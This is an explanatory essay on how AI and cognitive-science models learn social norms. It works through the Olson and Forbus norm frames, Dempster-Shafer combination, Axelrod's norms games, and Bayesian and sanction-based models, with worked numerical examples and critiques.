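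An observer in a cafeteria can easily see whether customers clear their own dishes, but not whether they have to. Malle and colleagues suggest looking at how uniform the behaviour is, because people queue for ice cream in much the same way but eat it in many different ways. Uniformity is a useful clue, but it can mislead because some behaviour is uniform without a norm, such as holding an ice-cream cone upright, which nearly everyone does.

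Malle and colleagues also consider the consequences of behaviour. Everyone at an ice cream stand would rather order at once, so people who wait are giving up something they want, perhaps because of a norm. Behaviour that benefits others, such as tipping or holding a door, also suggests a norm. If an act is rare and harms others, like taking somebody's ice cream, there may be a norm against it. But people also make sacrifices for their own reasons, as when they train for a marathon, and a generous act may be optional. An agent would have to work out what people want and what they gave up. Malle and colleagues said in 2019 that no existing algorithm could do this.

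Instruction is the clearest sign of demand, followed by disapproval. Praise is harder to interpret because, as Malle and colleagues note, approval is more common when people do more than a norm requires. People are rarely praised for standing in line, for example. An agent that treated praise as a sign of obligation would wrongly learn that visitors must help strangers find books, and might miss that they must queue.

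Mixing kinds of evidence causes fewer problems when they all concern the same condition, whether compliance or demand. In experiments described in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, people teaching norms to a simulated robot naturally used both instructions and feedback on its actions, and chose between them according to how expert the robot seemed. The paper's algorithm learns from both together. Instructions and feedback both express what the teacher wants, so combining them needn't confuse demand with compliance, though neither shows how many people comply.

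Conduct can also be good evidence of what people ought to do if someone has chosen the right people to observe. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little have an agent infer from expert demonstrations which actions may be obligatory or permitted. An expert showing a robot how to behave is presumably trying to follow the rules. A robot watching ordinary library visitors can't assume this, so it has to find out separately whether they do what they demand of each other.

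## Evaluation and prevalence as separate values

The program that Olson and Forbus presented at a conference in November 2021 learns about norms from English sentences and stores what it learns in records called **norm frames**. Each frame has one slot for how people judge a behaviour, its **evaluation**, and another for how often the behaviour happens, its **prevalence**. The value in one slot does not restrict the value in the other, which makes this a **separate-conditions model**.

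Norm frames for making noise would distinguish the two libraries that a single interval couldn't. The library that is quiet only by habit would have the values "optional" and "never", and the one that is noisy although every visitor demands quiet would have "impermissible" and "continuously".

### Four slots

In AI, a frame is a form with named blanks for a program to fill in. A norm frame has four:

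| Slot | What it holds | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | the action or state that the norm is about | everyday human actions and states |
| Context | the place where the norm applies | everyday locations, or none in particular |
| Evaluation | whether people must, may or must not do it there | obligatory, optional, impermissible |
| Prevalence | how often it happens there | continuously, often, sometimes, rarely, never |

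An agent that can't settle on one value can use a broader label. The broader labels for evaluations are "permissible" and "omissible". For prevalence, they are "more than sometimes", which covers "continuously" and "often", and "less than sometimes", which covers "rarely" and "never".

A frame must have a behaviour and at least one of the two values; the rest is optional. Olson and Forbus take this idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in 1967 that logicians should treat an event as an object so that they can attach any number of facts to it. The program likewise gives each norm a name, such as "norm1", and attaches separate statements to it: norm1 is about eating, norm1 applies on buses, norm1 happens rarely. An agent that has only heard that people often cry at funerals can store that and leave the evaluation blank until somebody tells it whether mourners are supposed to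 cry. Under the joint definition, the same agent would have evidence for only one condition and couldn't yet determine whether crying at funerals was a norm.

Prevalence here means how often a behaviour occurs, whereas Malle and colleagues usually use the word for the share of people who comply with an instruction. The two rise together for prescriptions but move in opposite directions for prohibitions. If hardly anyone shouts in a library, shouting has low prevalence and the ban on it has high compliance. A statement of frequency also doesn't specify a share of people. "People often cry at funerals" could mean that a few mourners cry at nearly every funeral, or that nearly everyone cries at some of them, so it's not obvious how to compare "often" with a compliance threshold such as 50%.

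Norm frames also lack a slot for the community and a number for demand strength, both of which Malle and colleagues included in their 2020 format. The program does record each sentence and who said it, so a designer could still sort the evidence by speaker afterwards. But without a number for demand strength, the evaluation slot can't distinguish a mild expectation from a strict requirement.

### Which frames count as norms

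Filling in a frame doesn't make it a norm. Olson and Forbus describe a frame as a "potential norm", and then define two kinds of actual norm. A frame is a descriptive norm if its prevalence is "often" or "continuously", and an injunctive norm if its evaluation is "obligatory" or "impermissible". It can be both or neither, as in these made-up cases:

| | Often or continuously | Sometimes, rarely or never |
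|---|---|---|
| **Obligatory** | both (queuing at a counter) | injunctive only (wiping down the machines in a badly kept gym) |
| **Optional** | descriptive only (putting milk in coffee) | neither (whistling at a bus stop) |
| **Impermissible** | both (speeding on an empty motorway) | injunctive only (shouting in a library) |

Olson and Forbus's first example of a frame is eating on the bus, which they describe as omissible and rare. It doesn't qualify as either kind of norm, though it would be an injunctive norm if they used "omissible" to mean "impermissible".

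The label "both" applies to queuing, which is obligatory and frequent, but also to speeding, which is impermissible and frequent, so an agent has to look at the values themselves to find out whether a community follows its own rules. A designer who prefers the joint definition can approximate it from these values by accepting frames that are obligatory and frequent, or impermissible and infrequent. This would include queuing and the ban on shouting and exclude the other four. The values can't be recovered from the joint definition, because a frame classed only as "not a norm" could be missing either compliance or demand.

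The definition of a descriptive norm also leaves out abstaining. Psychologists use the term for whatever most people do, which includes not littering. But a frame for littering with the value "never" doesn't count as a descriptive norm here, because only frequent behaviours qualify. Adding "rarely" and "never" to the definition would cover norms of abstaining. It would also admit many trivial norms, such as not salting one's coffee, but perhaps that does little harm when the label only describes what people do.

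### From sentences to slots

The program decides which slot to fill from the form of a sentence. Commands and statements about what one should do fill the evaluation slot, and statements about how often people do something fill the prevalence slot:

| Wording | Slot | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "ought to", "should", "must", or a plain command ("Sit in church") | evaluation | obligatory |
| "can", "may" | evaluation | optional |
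| "should not", "must not", "cannot", "do not" | evaluation | impermissible |
| "people often ..." | prevalence | often |
| "people rarely ..." | prevalence | rarely |

In the slides for *Learning Norms via NL Teachings*, Olson and Forbus give the example of a friend who says that we shouldn't cheat, but that we do cheat sometimes. The program can store both claims because they go into different slots of one frame.

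The program turns "You should not eat in the bathroom" into a frame in three steps. First, a parser translates the sentence into logical statements that somebody eats, that this happens in a bathroom, and that a "not" and an "ought" apply to the whole. Next, a set of rules extracts an evaluation, a behaviour and a place from these statements, in this case "impermissible", "eating" and "bathroom". Finally, the program looks for an existing frame with the same behaviour and place. If it finds one, it adds the sentence to the evidence for that frame. Otherwise, it creates a new frame.

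The rules also help the program interpret ambiguous words. In "You can run in the park", the word "run" could describe flowing water, but the program looks for a human action after "you can", so it drops that meaning. When a sentence names no place, as in "You should not steal", the program fills in the most general location it has.

Olson and Forbus read "can" as "optional" because they assume, following the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers are as specific as possible. A bus driver who thought that passengers had to eat would have told them to, so "You can eat on the bus" implies that they needn't. Questions are different, because somebody who asks "Can I eat here?" has already decided to eat and only wants to know whether it's forbidden.

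"Must" causes more trouble because English speakers use it both for duties and for means to an end. Olson and Forbus acknowledge the problem, but their table of words has only one entry for "must". "You must press the bell to stop the bus" describes how the bus works, but the program would apparently treat it as a duty to press the bell. The table also gives "should" and "must" the same value, although "must" is usually stronger.

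A more basic limit is that the program does not observe behavior. Both slots record what people say, so the prevalence value can be wrong. In Bicchieri's example, a community falsely believes that nearly everyone abstains from premarital sex. Its members' reports would produce a frame that gives the prevalence of premarital sex as "rarely" or "never".

### Eating on the bus

People contradict each other, so the program combines their statements using Dempster-Shafer theory. It treats each slot as a separate question, with the slot's values as the possible answers. Each sentence assigns a mass of 0.9 to the value it expresses and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, because Olson and Forbus assume that trust in a speaker is never complete. Dempster's rule then combines the masses.

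In their main example, an agent hears five statements about eating on the bus. They show the resulting intervals for "permissible" in a chart. The intervals below come from applying the rule to each of the three statuses:

| Speaker | Statement | Optional | Impermissible | Obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus driver | You may eat | [0.900, 1] | [0, 0.100] | [0, 0.100] |
| Close friend | You should not eat | [0.474, 0.526] | [0.474, 0.526] | [0, 0.053] |
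| Another friend | Do not eat | [0.083, 0.092] | [0.908, 0.917] | [0, 0.009] |
| Stranger | You should eat | [0.076, 0.085] | [0.839, 0.847] | [0.076, 0.085] |
| Sign | You can eat | [0.476, 0.481] | [0.476, 0.481] | [0.043, 0.048] |

The last row is easy to check. "Optional" is left standing if at least one of its two sources is reliable, which has a probability of 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and the other three sources are all unreliable, which has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001. The product is 0.00099, and "impermissible" gets the same. "Obligatory" has one source and four against it, so it gets 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00009. The chance that all five are unreliable is 0.00001. These four numbers add up to 0.00208, and dividing each by the total gives the lower ends of the intervals and their common width of 0.005. (Olson and Forbus print slightly different figures for "obligatory", [0.04, 0.043].)

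The remaining 0.998 of the original mass belonged to combinations in which reliable speakers contradict each other. Dempster's rule throws all of it away.

The program accepts a status when the centre of its interval is at least 0.9. After talking to the driver, it would therefore accept that eating is optional. It would drop this after the first friend, accept that eating is impermissible after the second friend, and end up accepting neither. The final intervals don't depend on the order of the five statements, which is an advantage over the weighted average that Sarathy and colleagues use. But the order does affect what the agent accepts along the way.

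### A narrow interval and a divided bus

In Dempster-Shafer theory, a very narrow interval such as [0.476, 0.481] normally means that an agent has plenty of evidence. Here the agent has advice from four people and a sign, but it still can't determine whether eating a sandwich is permitted.

This result could come from a bus where about half the passengers think eating is fine and half object to it, or from one where all the passengers agree and some of the agent's informants were mistaken. The interval can't distinguish these cases because the theory assumes that exactly one of the three statuses is true. A belief of 0.476 in "optional" measures the support for "optional" being the true status, not the share of passengers who think so, and the slot has no value for "the passengers disagree".

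An exact tie at least leaves the agent undecided. A near tie is more misleading, because each extra statement on one side makes the odds about ten times as large. If equally trusted speakers call eating either optional or impermissible, the rule gives:

| Say optional | Say impermissible | Interval for "optional" | Status accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | [0.47, 0.53] | none |
| 2 | 1 | [0.91, 0.92] | optional |
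| 50 | 50 | [0.50, 0.50] | none |
| 51 | 50 | [0.91, 0.91] | optional |
| 60 | 40 | [1.00, 1.00] | optional |
| 100 | 0 | [1.00, 1.00] | optional |

A majority of one is enough for the program to accept a status, and it treats a bus on which 40 people in 100 object to eating the same as a bus on which nobody does. A plain average of the hundred answers would be 0.6, which would at least show that many people disagree. Their objections are part of what the agent is trying to find out, not mistaken reports of the majority's opinion. Ignoring the minority would be sensible if the hundred people were witnesses reporting whether a limb fell on a car. If 60 witnesses say that it did and 40 say that it didn't, and each of them is right nine times out of ten, it almost certainly fell.

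The rule also does not account for the order of values in the prevalence slot. If one passenger says that people often eat on the bus and another says that they sometimes do, most listeners would conclude that eating is fairly common. The program instead treats the two statements as contradictory and gives each value an interval of [0.47, 0.53], just as it would for "continuously" and "never".

Neither fault comes from keeping evaluation and prevalence separate. The program stores every sentence with the frame it supports, so a designer could replace Dempster's rule with a count of the speakers who gave each answer, and keep the four slots.

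### Testing the program

Olson and Forbus tested the program on 235 sentences. A hundred of them introduced norms, half as imperatives and half as statements about frequency. They wrote some of these themselves and simplified others from etiquette books and websites. The other 135 introduced no norms. Some came from simplified Wikipedia articles on subjects such as Immanuel Kant and mathematics. Others were very short stories designed to mislead the program, such as "Karli yelled in the library", which mentions the same behaviour and place as "You should not yell in the library".

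The first experiment tested whether the program could identify sentences that introduced norms. The program built frames for all 100 that did and rejected 131 of the 135 that didn't. The four it wrongly accepted were similar in structure to sentences that did introduce norms.

In the second experiment, Olson and Forbus asked the program questions about what it had learned, such as "How often is someone singing at a recital?" It answered all 47 questions about evaluation and all 47 about prevalence correctly. There were fewer questions than sentences because some sentences shared a frame. For example, the sentences included both "You can eat in the kitchen" and "You should eat in the kitchen", so the correct answer was "permissible", which covers "optional" and "obligatory". Dempster's rule supports this answer, giving "permissible" [0.95, 1] but "optional" and "obligatory" only [0.47, 0.53]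 each.

The stealing example best shows the purpose of the design. Given the sentences "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal", the program answered "impermissible" when asked how it evaluates stealing and "sometimes" when asked how often people steal.

These scores show that the parser, the rules and the arithmetic work together. They are much weaker evidence of how the program would handle ordinary speech, because the same researchers wrote the rules and assembled the sentences, made sure that every wording pattern appeared among them, and then asked about sentences the program had just read. People often express norms less directly, by saying "I wouldn't do that if I were you" or "We usually take our shoes off", and a program that sorts sentences by their form could easily miss or misclassify these. For example, a host who says "We usually take our shoes off" to a guest in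 muddy boots is making a demand, but the program could record it as a report of a habit.

The experiments also didn't compare the frames with any actual community. Olson and Forbus say they were testing whether the program's beliefs matched its sentences, not whether those beliefs were desirable. The experiments therefore don't show how often real evaluations and real frequencies diverge, or whether an agent with both values behaves better than an agent with one.

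### Dropping prevalence

Olson and Forbus mostly set the prevalence slot aside in their later work. In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (2023), they still list it among the four slots but ignore it because they are only concerned with reasoning about duties. They also narrow the word "norm" to an evaluative attitude about what should or shouldn't happen. Olson's 2025 dissertation likewise defines a norm as an evaluative judgement, and its frames contain only a behaviour, a context and an evaluation. A footnote mentions that a prevalence slot could be added.

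Olson also repeated the language test without the sentences about frequency. A revised program found 48 of 50 sentences that expressed norms and rejected 53 of 55 that didn't. For example, it missed "You can play songs at concerts" and mistook "Jack was reading on the airplane" for a norm. All 48 frames it built from the sentences it found had the right meaning.

The new frames can hold much more detail. In one of Olson's examples, Karli tells a robot not to cook peppers with a plastic spatula, and later adds that she is okay with it if her son is asleep. Olson suggests that the robot can fill in the context slot later without changing anything else. But the evaluation slot still holds "impermissible", so the completed frame forbids the plastic spatula while the son is asleep, which is the opposite of what Karli meant. An exception needs its own frame with the value "optional". Filling slots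 one at a time is easy only when each new sentence adds to the earlier ones without qualifying them.

One reason Olson gives for learning people's normative beliefs is to predict what they will do, but leaving out prevalence can make those predictions wrong. Olson also stresses that belief and conduct often differ, and imagines a man who sincerely believes that shoes are obligatory but never wears them. An agent that knew only his belief would wrongly predict that he wears shoes, an error it could avoid by also recording how often he wears them.

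### The norms of the Flarps

The man without shoes belongs to an imaginary people called the Flarps. Olson uses them to explain how an agent could work out what a whole population believes. In the example, you are visiting Karli, who has moved to the Flarps' island. In the library, she tells you that you don't have to wear shoes in public. Later, in a coffee shop, you see a boss scolding a barista named Demarcus, who then yells at a customer to put on shoes.

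The 2021 program would trust both speakers equally. Olson instead gives each statement its own reliability, meaning the probability that it expresses what the speaker really believes. Karli was speaking freely, so her statement gets 0.9. Demarcus was under pressure, so his gets only 0.3. Karli's statement is also ambiguous, because "you don't have to" leaves open whether shoes are optional or forbidden. Her mass therefore goes to the pair {optional, impermissible}, or "omissible", without favouring either. Dempster's rule combines the two statements like this:

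| | Karli: omissible (0.9) | Karli: no information (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Demarcus: obligatory (0.3) | contradiction, 0.27 | obligatory, 0.03 |
| Demarcus: no information (0.7) | omissible, 0.63 | any status, 0.07 |

Dropping the contradiction and dividing the rest by 0.73 gives a mass of 0.863 for "omissible", 0.041 for "obligatory" and 0.096 for no information. The interval for "omissible" is [0.863, 0.959]. Its centre is 0.911, just above the threshold of 0.9, so the agent concludes that the Flarps believe shoes are omissible.

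That conclusion is fragile. If Demarcus's reliability were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the centre would fall to 0.89 and the agent would reach no conclusion, so it matters a good deal where the reliabilities come from. Olson suggests that listeners estimate them by introspection, asking how often they would say what they really think in a library, or right after their boss had told them off. This may be roughly what people do. But Olson admits that an artificial agent, which has no such experience, would have nothing to start from.

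Olson also amends Dempster's rule in two ways. First, the agent must keep some doubt about every speaker, because if it trusted Karli completely, her word would cancel whatever Demarcus said. Second, going over the same statement twice must not make the agent more confident. Karli can still raise its confidence by making the same point in ten separate conversations, since each counts as new evidence. Olson suggests that a future version could use only each person's most recent statement.

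The step from one Flarp's belief to the whole group's is a harder problem. Olson sets out the reasoning in four premises: Karli is reliable, she said that shoes are omissible, a belief of an agent is a belief of the agent's group, and Karli is a Flarp. The conclusion is that the Flarps believe that shoes are omissible. The third premise is doubtful, because it implies that the Flarps believe two incompatible things if Karli and Demarcus sincerely disagree. Olson's calculation avoids this by assuming that two Flarps who disagree can't both be reliable, but sincere people in real communities often disagree.

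This premise makes the model much less demanding about numbers than the joint definition. A single statement from a trusted Flarp gives an interval of [0.9, 1], so the agent attributes a belief to the entire population after one conversation. Olson recognises that this could amount to prejudice, since the agent would expect the belief from Flarps it has never met. Olson also says that disagreement should appear as uncertainty, which it does for Karli and Demarcus. But the rule leaves almost no uncertainty when 60 equally trusted Flarps are on one side and 40 are on the other.

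Olson's dissertation adds a label, "non-optional", that helps when a community is split between opposite demands. It covers both "obligatory" and "impermissible". Suppose one concertgoer says that you should applaud between movements and another says that you shouldn't. With a reliability of 0.9 each, "obligatory" and "impermissible" each get [0.47, 0.53], and "non-optional" gets [0.95, 1]. A newcomer would learn that people care about applause, but not which way to behave. Averaging the two demands would wrongly suggest that applause is up to each listener.

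### Beliefs and demands

The dissertation also redefines evaluation. In 2021, Olson and Forbus treated an injunctive norm as something that people can demand of one another. By 2025, Olson was trying to determine what people privately believe, and treated what they say as imperfect evidence. Olson argues that it is easy to check empirically whether enough people demand compliance, but that nobody can observe another person's beliefs directly.

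Demarcus demanded that the customer put on shoes. Under the demand condition, his shout counts in full, whatever he thinks about footwear. In Olson's model it barely counts, because he may not have meant it. If every barista on the island shouted at barefoot customers for fear of the boss, while privately seeing nothing wrong with bare feet, a perfectly accurate version of Olson's model would classify shoes as not obligatory, and a visitor who relied on that result would be shouted at for entering the coffee shop barefoot.

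What an agent needs to know depends on its purpose. An agent trying to avoid trouble in the coffee shop needs to know what people demand, but what they believe is a better guide to whether the shoe rule would survive the boss's retirement. A frame with a single evaluation slot can't record both demands and beliefs, and the dissertation's version also can't record how many Flarps wear shoes.

### Whether to adopt what a community believes

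An agent that has correctly learned a community's norms still has to decide whether to follow them. Olson uses Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a warning. Twitter users turned it racist and misogynistic within a day. Olson proposes giving an agent a few moral axioms, such as that harming someone is impermissible. The agent still records what the community believes, but it adopts a norm as its own only if the axioms and its knowledge of the world don't already give a different answer.

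To test this, Olson used 109 descriptions of bad behaviour from psychological studies of moral development. Thirty-four were moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and 75 broke conventions, such as eating with one's fingers. In an "Inverted World", every teacher reversed the labels, so that hitting people was obligatory. Without axioms, the agent adopted all the inverted norms and got none of the 34 moral cases right. With seven axioms, it got 28 right, while still adopting 74 of the 75 inverted conventions. It rejected the one about talking back to a teacher because its knowledge base linked this to harm.

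All six failures involved duties to do something, like helping an injured person. The agent got all 27 prohibition cases right, but only one of the seven duty cases. This is because a ban on harming people logically forbids every particular way of harming them, including hitting, while a duty to help people doesn't logically require any particular act of helping. Olson compares this to Kant's distinction between perfect duties, which specify exactly what to do or avoid, and imperfect duties, which leave room for judgement.

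The result also depends on hand-written knowledge. Olson chose the seven axioms and added 120 facts and 20 rules to the knowledge base, including one that banishing someone because of a disability is discriminatory. Even so, under the axiom against harm, a surgeon would be wrong to cut into a patient. Olson suggests that such a contradiction may be useful because it could alert a human to a moral dilemma.

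## Models that read norms from compliance and sanctions

Olson and Forbus's program learns norms from what people tell it, but people often show what they demand only when somebody breaks a rule. Several computational models therefore use sanctions instead of stated demands. Some define a norm as compliance and sanctions, while others treat these as effects of the norm that an observer can use as evidence that it exists.

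### Axelrod's two games

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the American political scientist Robert Axelrod defined a norm as existing to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and others often punish those they see acting differently. Like the joint definition, this has two parts, but punishment replaces demand. It also makes a norm a matter of degree and needs no thresholds.

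The definition also leaves open how to combine compliance and mutual demand. Suppose that 95% of a town's cyclists stop at red lights, and passers-by scold one in five of those who don't. In the same town, 60% of dog owners clean up after their dogs, and passers-by scold four in five of the rest. Both rules are norms to some extent, but the definition doesn't determine which is stronger.

Axelrod used a computer simulation called the norms game to study how norms arise. Twenty players each get a chance to defect, that is, to break a rule for private gain at everyone else's expense. The probability that any given player will see the defection is set at random for each chance. A second version, the metanorms game, also lets players punish those who saw a defection and did not punish it.

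| Event | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| A player defects | the defector gains 3, each of the other 19 loses 1 |
| A player punishes a defector | the punisher loses 2, the defector loses 9 |
| A player punishes someone who let a defection pass (metanorms game only) | the punisher loses 2, the other player loses 9 |

If everybody defects, each player gains 3 and loses 19, so all of them would be better off if nobody did.

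Two traits determine what a player does. A player defects whenever its *boldness* is greater than the probability of being seen, and its *vengefulness* is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. After four rounds, the most successful players leave two copies of themselves, the least successful leave none, and small random mutations alter the copies.

Punishment is a strong deterrent in this game if players use it. A defector with a 50% chance of being seen by each of the others can expect 9.5 witnesses. If they all punished, the defector would lose 85.5 points for a gain of 3. But a punisher loses 2 points each time, so players who leave the punishing to others do better and multiply. Vengefulness falls, boldness rises, and the norm collapses. Axelrod concluded this from five runs of 100 generations, although these runs ended in three quite different ways. In the metanorms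 game, the norm was firmly established in all five runs.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both games and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They confirmed that the norm nearly always collapses in the first game. In the metanorms game, they also found the norm established in almost every run after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed in the long term.

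The cause is the norm's own success. If all players punish, defecting puts a player ahead of the others only when the chance of being seen is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. (The defection itself puts the defector 4 points ahead of any other player. If everybody sees it, the defector loses 171 points and each other player loses 2 by punishing, a difference of 169.) Defections then become so rare that vengefulness hardly affects anyone's payoff and drifts at random. By the time somebody defects again, there may be too few punishers left to stop defection from spreading.

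Raising the gain from defecting from 3 to 10 made the norm more secure, because players then broke the rule often enough for others to notice who was failing to punish. The norm survived in almost all runs. Dividing the two payoffs for punishing non-punishers by ten soon made the norm collapse. Galan and Izquierdo consider these smaller payoffs more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom at those who fail to grumble. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems*, later re-examined other assumptions behind evaluations of the model, focusing on computer networks that have no central authority to enforce rules.

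In both games, a norm consists of compliance and punishment. In the simulations, however, a norm counts as established when boldness is low and vengefulness is high. Vengefulness is a readiness to punish, which a player can have without punishing anybody, so this criterion is closer to the demand condition than the wording of Axelrod's definition suggests.

### Inferring a hidden norm

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) models how a visitor to a foreign cafeteria might work out whether people are supposed to return their trays. The visitor sees one customer carry a tray across the room to a return station. A second customer leaves a tray on the table, and a third scolds the second.

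In this model, the norm is a hidden fact that either holds in the cafeteria or doesn't. If it holds, an *actor* is more likely to comply, and a *judge* who sees a violation is more likely to object. An observer who sees how actors and judges behave can therefore use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to estimate how likely it is that the norm holds.

Suppose the visitor starts out undecided. If there is a norm, 80% of customers return their trays, and 40% of witnesses object when somebody doesn't. If there is no norm, 30% return their trays anyway, and 5% of witnesses object. With these invented figures, the visitor's estimate changes as follows:

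| What the visitor sees | Probability of a norm |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| A customer returns a tray | 73% |
| A customer leaves a tray | 22% |
| A customer leaves a tray, and a witness says nothing | 15% |
| A customer leaves a tray, and a witness objects | 70% |

A violation that someone objects to is nearly as good evidence for the norm as compliance is. An agent that only counted how many customers returned their trays would miss this evidence.

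People also act on desires, and some customers may like tidying up. Tan and Ong compared three theories that ordinary people might hold about how norms and desires produce actions. In the "fully connected" model, a norm changes what people want and also affects their actions directly. In the "joint effect" model, a norm affects actions but not desires, as when someone does a duty they would rather not do. In the "desire mediation" model, a norm can affect actions only by changing what people want. They also tested two simpler models, one without norms and one without desires.

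Two hundred Americans read stories online about Bailey, who could return a tray or leave it, and Avery, who could drop crumpled paper in the street or hold on to it. In each story a bystander saw the violation and could object. Some participants estimated how likely the norm, the desires and the actions were, and Tan and Ong used these answers to set the numbers in the models. Others learned what the characters had done and then judged how likely the norm and the desires were. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and these judgements.

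| Model | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In both stories, participants thought the norm was less likely to exist after a violation and more likely again after the bystander objected, as in the worked example.

Tan and Ong favour the fully connected model, which had the highest average correlation across the two stories. The stronger evidence for it is the first group's answers. These participants thought that a norm changes what people want, an effect the joint effect model leaves out. They also thought that a norm changes what people do even when their desires stay the same, which the desire mediation model leaves out. The correlations are less decisive because each compares only a handful of average judgements. For the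 trays, the model without any norm did as well as the fully connected one. Many participants were sure from the start that the norm existed, so the evidence could change their minds only slightly.

Tan and Ong say they are describing how people intuitively understand norms, not offering a philosophical account of what norms are. This distinction matters to a designer who borrows the model for a robot, because a single yes-or-no norm, like Sarathy and colleagues' single interval, doesn't separate what people do from what they demand of each other. With the figures above, ten customers who return their trays make a norm about 18,000 times as likely as no norm. Ten who leave their trays and are each told off by a witness make it about 3,900 times as likely. The robot would be practically certain of a norm in both cafeterias, but it would have no record that customers follow the norm in the first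 and ignore it in the second.

### Learning from compliance alone

Tan Zhi-Xuan, first author on that study, later extended its approach from one actor and one judge to groups of artificial agents. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024), the agents live in a simulated orchard and eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Some agents have the job of cleaning the river, and others have to pay the cleaners in apples.

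A newcomer assumes that everyone pursues their own interests within a shared set of rules, and infers which rules best explain their behavior. For instance, if agents keep walking past ripe apples on somebody else's land, a rule against taking them becomes more likely. Believing in a norm here means expecting all the agents to comply with it nearly all the time. This includes the compliance condition but not the demand condition, since agents neither punish violations nor object to them. Each agent does, however, have a built-in penalty for breaking any norm it believes in.

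The newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms, which it had to identify from 68 candidates. It learned most of the five within 300 time steps, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error need millions. The exception was the duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to hand over the apples and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that there was no such duty. An observer who had also heard the cleaner complain about not being paid would have recognized the duty.

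The newcomer also believed in many norms that didn't exist. When there were five real norms, it had detected 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. In some runs it concluded that moving was forbidden when more than 55% of the river was dirty. Nobody had ever moved under those conditions, but only because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty. Customers' habit of leaving salt out of their coffee could be mistaken for a norm in the same way.

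Oldenburg and Tan also put together three agents that started with no norms. Each tried out rules it thought might hold, the others took this as evidence for those rules, and the group came to agree on several without enforcement. Many of the rules served no purpose. They wouldn't count as norms under the joint definition, because the agents followed them without demanding that others do so.

A separate experiment replaced old agents with new ones over several generations. New agents easily learned a ban on eating too many apples, even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. The duties died out even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because a young agent had few others in the same role to learn from.

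Oldenburg and Tan left sanctions out so that they could study how agents learn the content of norms separately from why they obey them. They suggest that sanctions in such a model would both show that a norm exists and give agents a reason to follow it. In Axelrod's games, punishment only gives players a reason to comply, since they don't have to find out what the rule is.

### Sanctioning as a convention

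*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines norms in three steps, using sanctions but not compliance.

A *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. Greeting people with "hello" is a convention if someone would say "duck duck duck" instead after all their memories were edited so that everyone in them greeted people that way. A *sanction* is anything people say or do that conveys social approval or disapproval. People follow conventions both in how they express approval or disapproval and in what they approve of. A behaviour is *normative* if a conventional pattern of sanctioning that extends across a large group of strangers encourages it or discourages its opposite. Leibo and colleagues treat the rules of a family or a circle of friends separately because these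 depend on the history between particular people.

Driving on the correct side of the road is both a convention and a norm. Skilful woodworking is a norm because other people encourage it, but it is not a convention in this sense, because woodworkers do what keeps a table standing and would do so even if nobody had done it before. The usual keyboard layout is plausibly a convention but not a norm, since typists learn it because everyone else has, and nobody disapproves of a colleague who uses another one.

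The woodworking example shows how far this definition is from a demand-based one. People admire a well-made table, but they don't insist that others make one. Helping a stranger find a book in the library would also be normative if people generally praise it, even though it is optional and Malle and colleagues would not call it a norm.

The definition covers rules that people uphold but also break. If drivers generally condemn speeding and generally speed, not speeding is still normative. The sanctioning has to be common, though how common is unclear. Leibo and colleagues write at one point that everyone takes part in reproducing a convention of the widest scope, and few patterns of disapproval could meet that standard.

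In Axelrod's games, a sanction takes 9 points from the punished player. For Leibo and colleagues, a sanction is mainly information, and much of its effect is on third parties, who can learn a norm entirely from gossip. If you tell a friend that the president behaved appallingly, the president doesn't hear it, but your friend learns something about how presidents ought to behave.

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) model the mind on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. In their account, a person acts by completing a pattern, in effect answering the question of what someone like them does in a situation like this. Remembered sanctions make particular completions more or less likely. Leibo and colleagues argue that this is simpler than theories in which people maximise rewards, because the modeller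 doesn't have to invent numbers for the rewards. Axelrod's games support the objection to invented numbers, because a change of payoffs easily reversed the results. It is more doubtful that a language model trained on a vast amount of text is a simpler assumption than six payoffs.

The 2026 paper also contains a stricter formal statement, which describes a sanction as information that reverses which of two actions is more likely. Suppose a visitor to the noisy but strict library has an 80% chance of talking, and a frown reduces it to 60%. Talking is still the more likely action, so the frown isn't a sanction under this statement. A library full of people frowning without success would then have no sanctions and no norm, so the existence of a norm would again depend on compliance. This is probably unintended, since the definition that follows only requires a sanction to make the action less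 likely.

Leibo and colleagues conjecture that populations will tend to keep their norms and that newcomers will adopt them, because every sanction discourages violations and also sets a precedent for further sanctioning. Long runs of the metanorms game are evidence against this, but in that game punishers lose payoff each time they punish, and players have no memory of how others dealt with earlier defectors.

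### NormGym

If sanctions define norms, an agent should be able to learn an unfamiliar norm by watching whom people sanction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test of this in *NormGym*. They define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions that others can observe.

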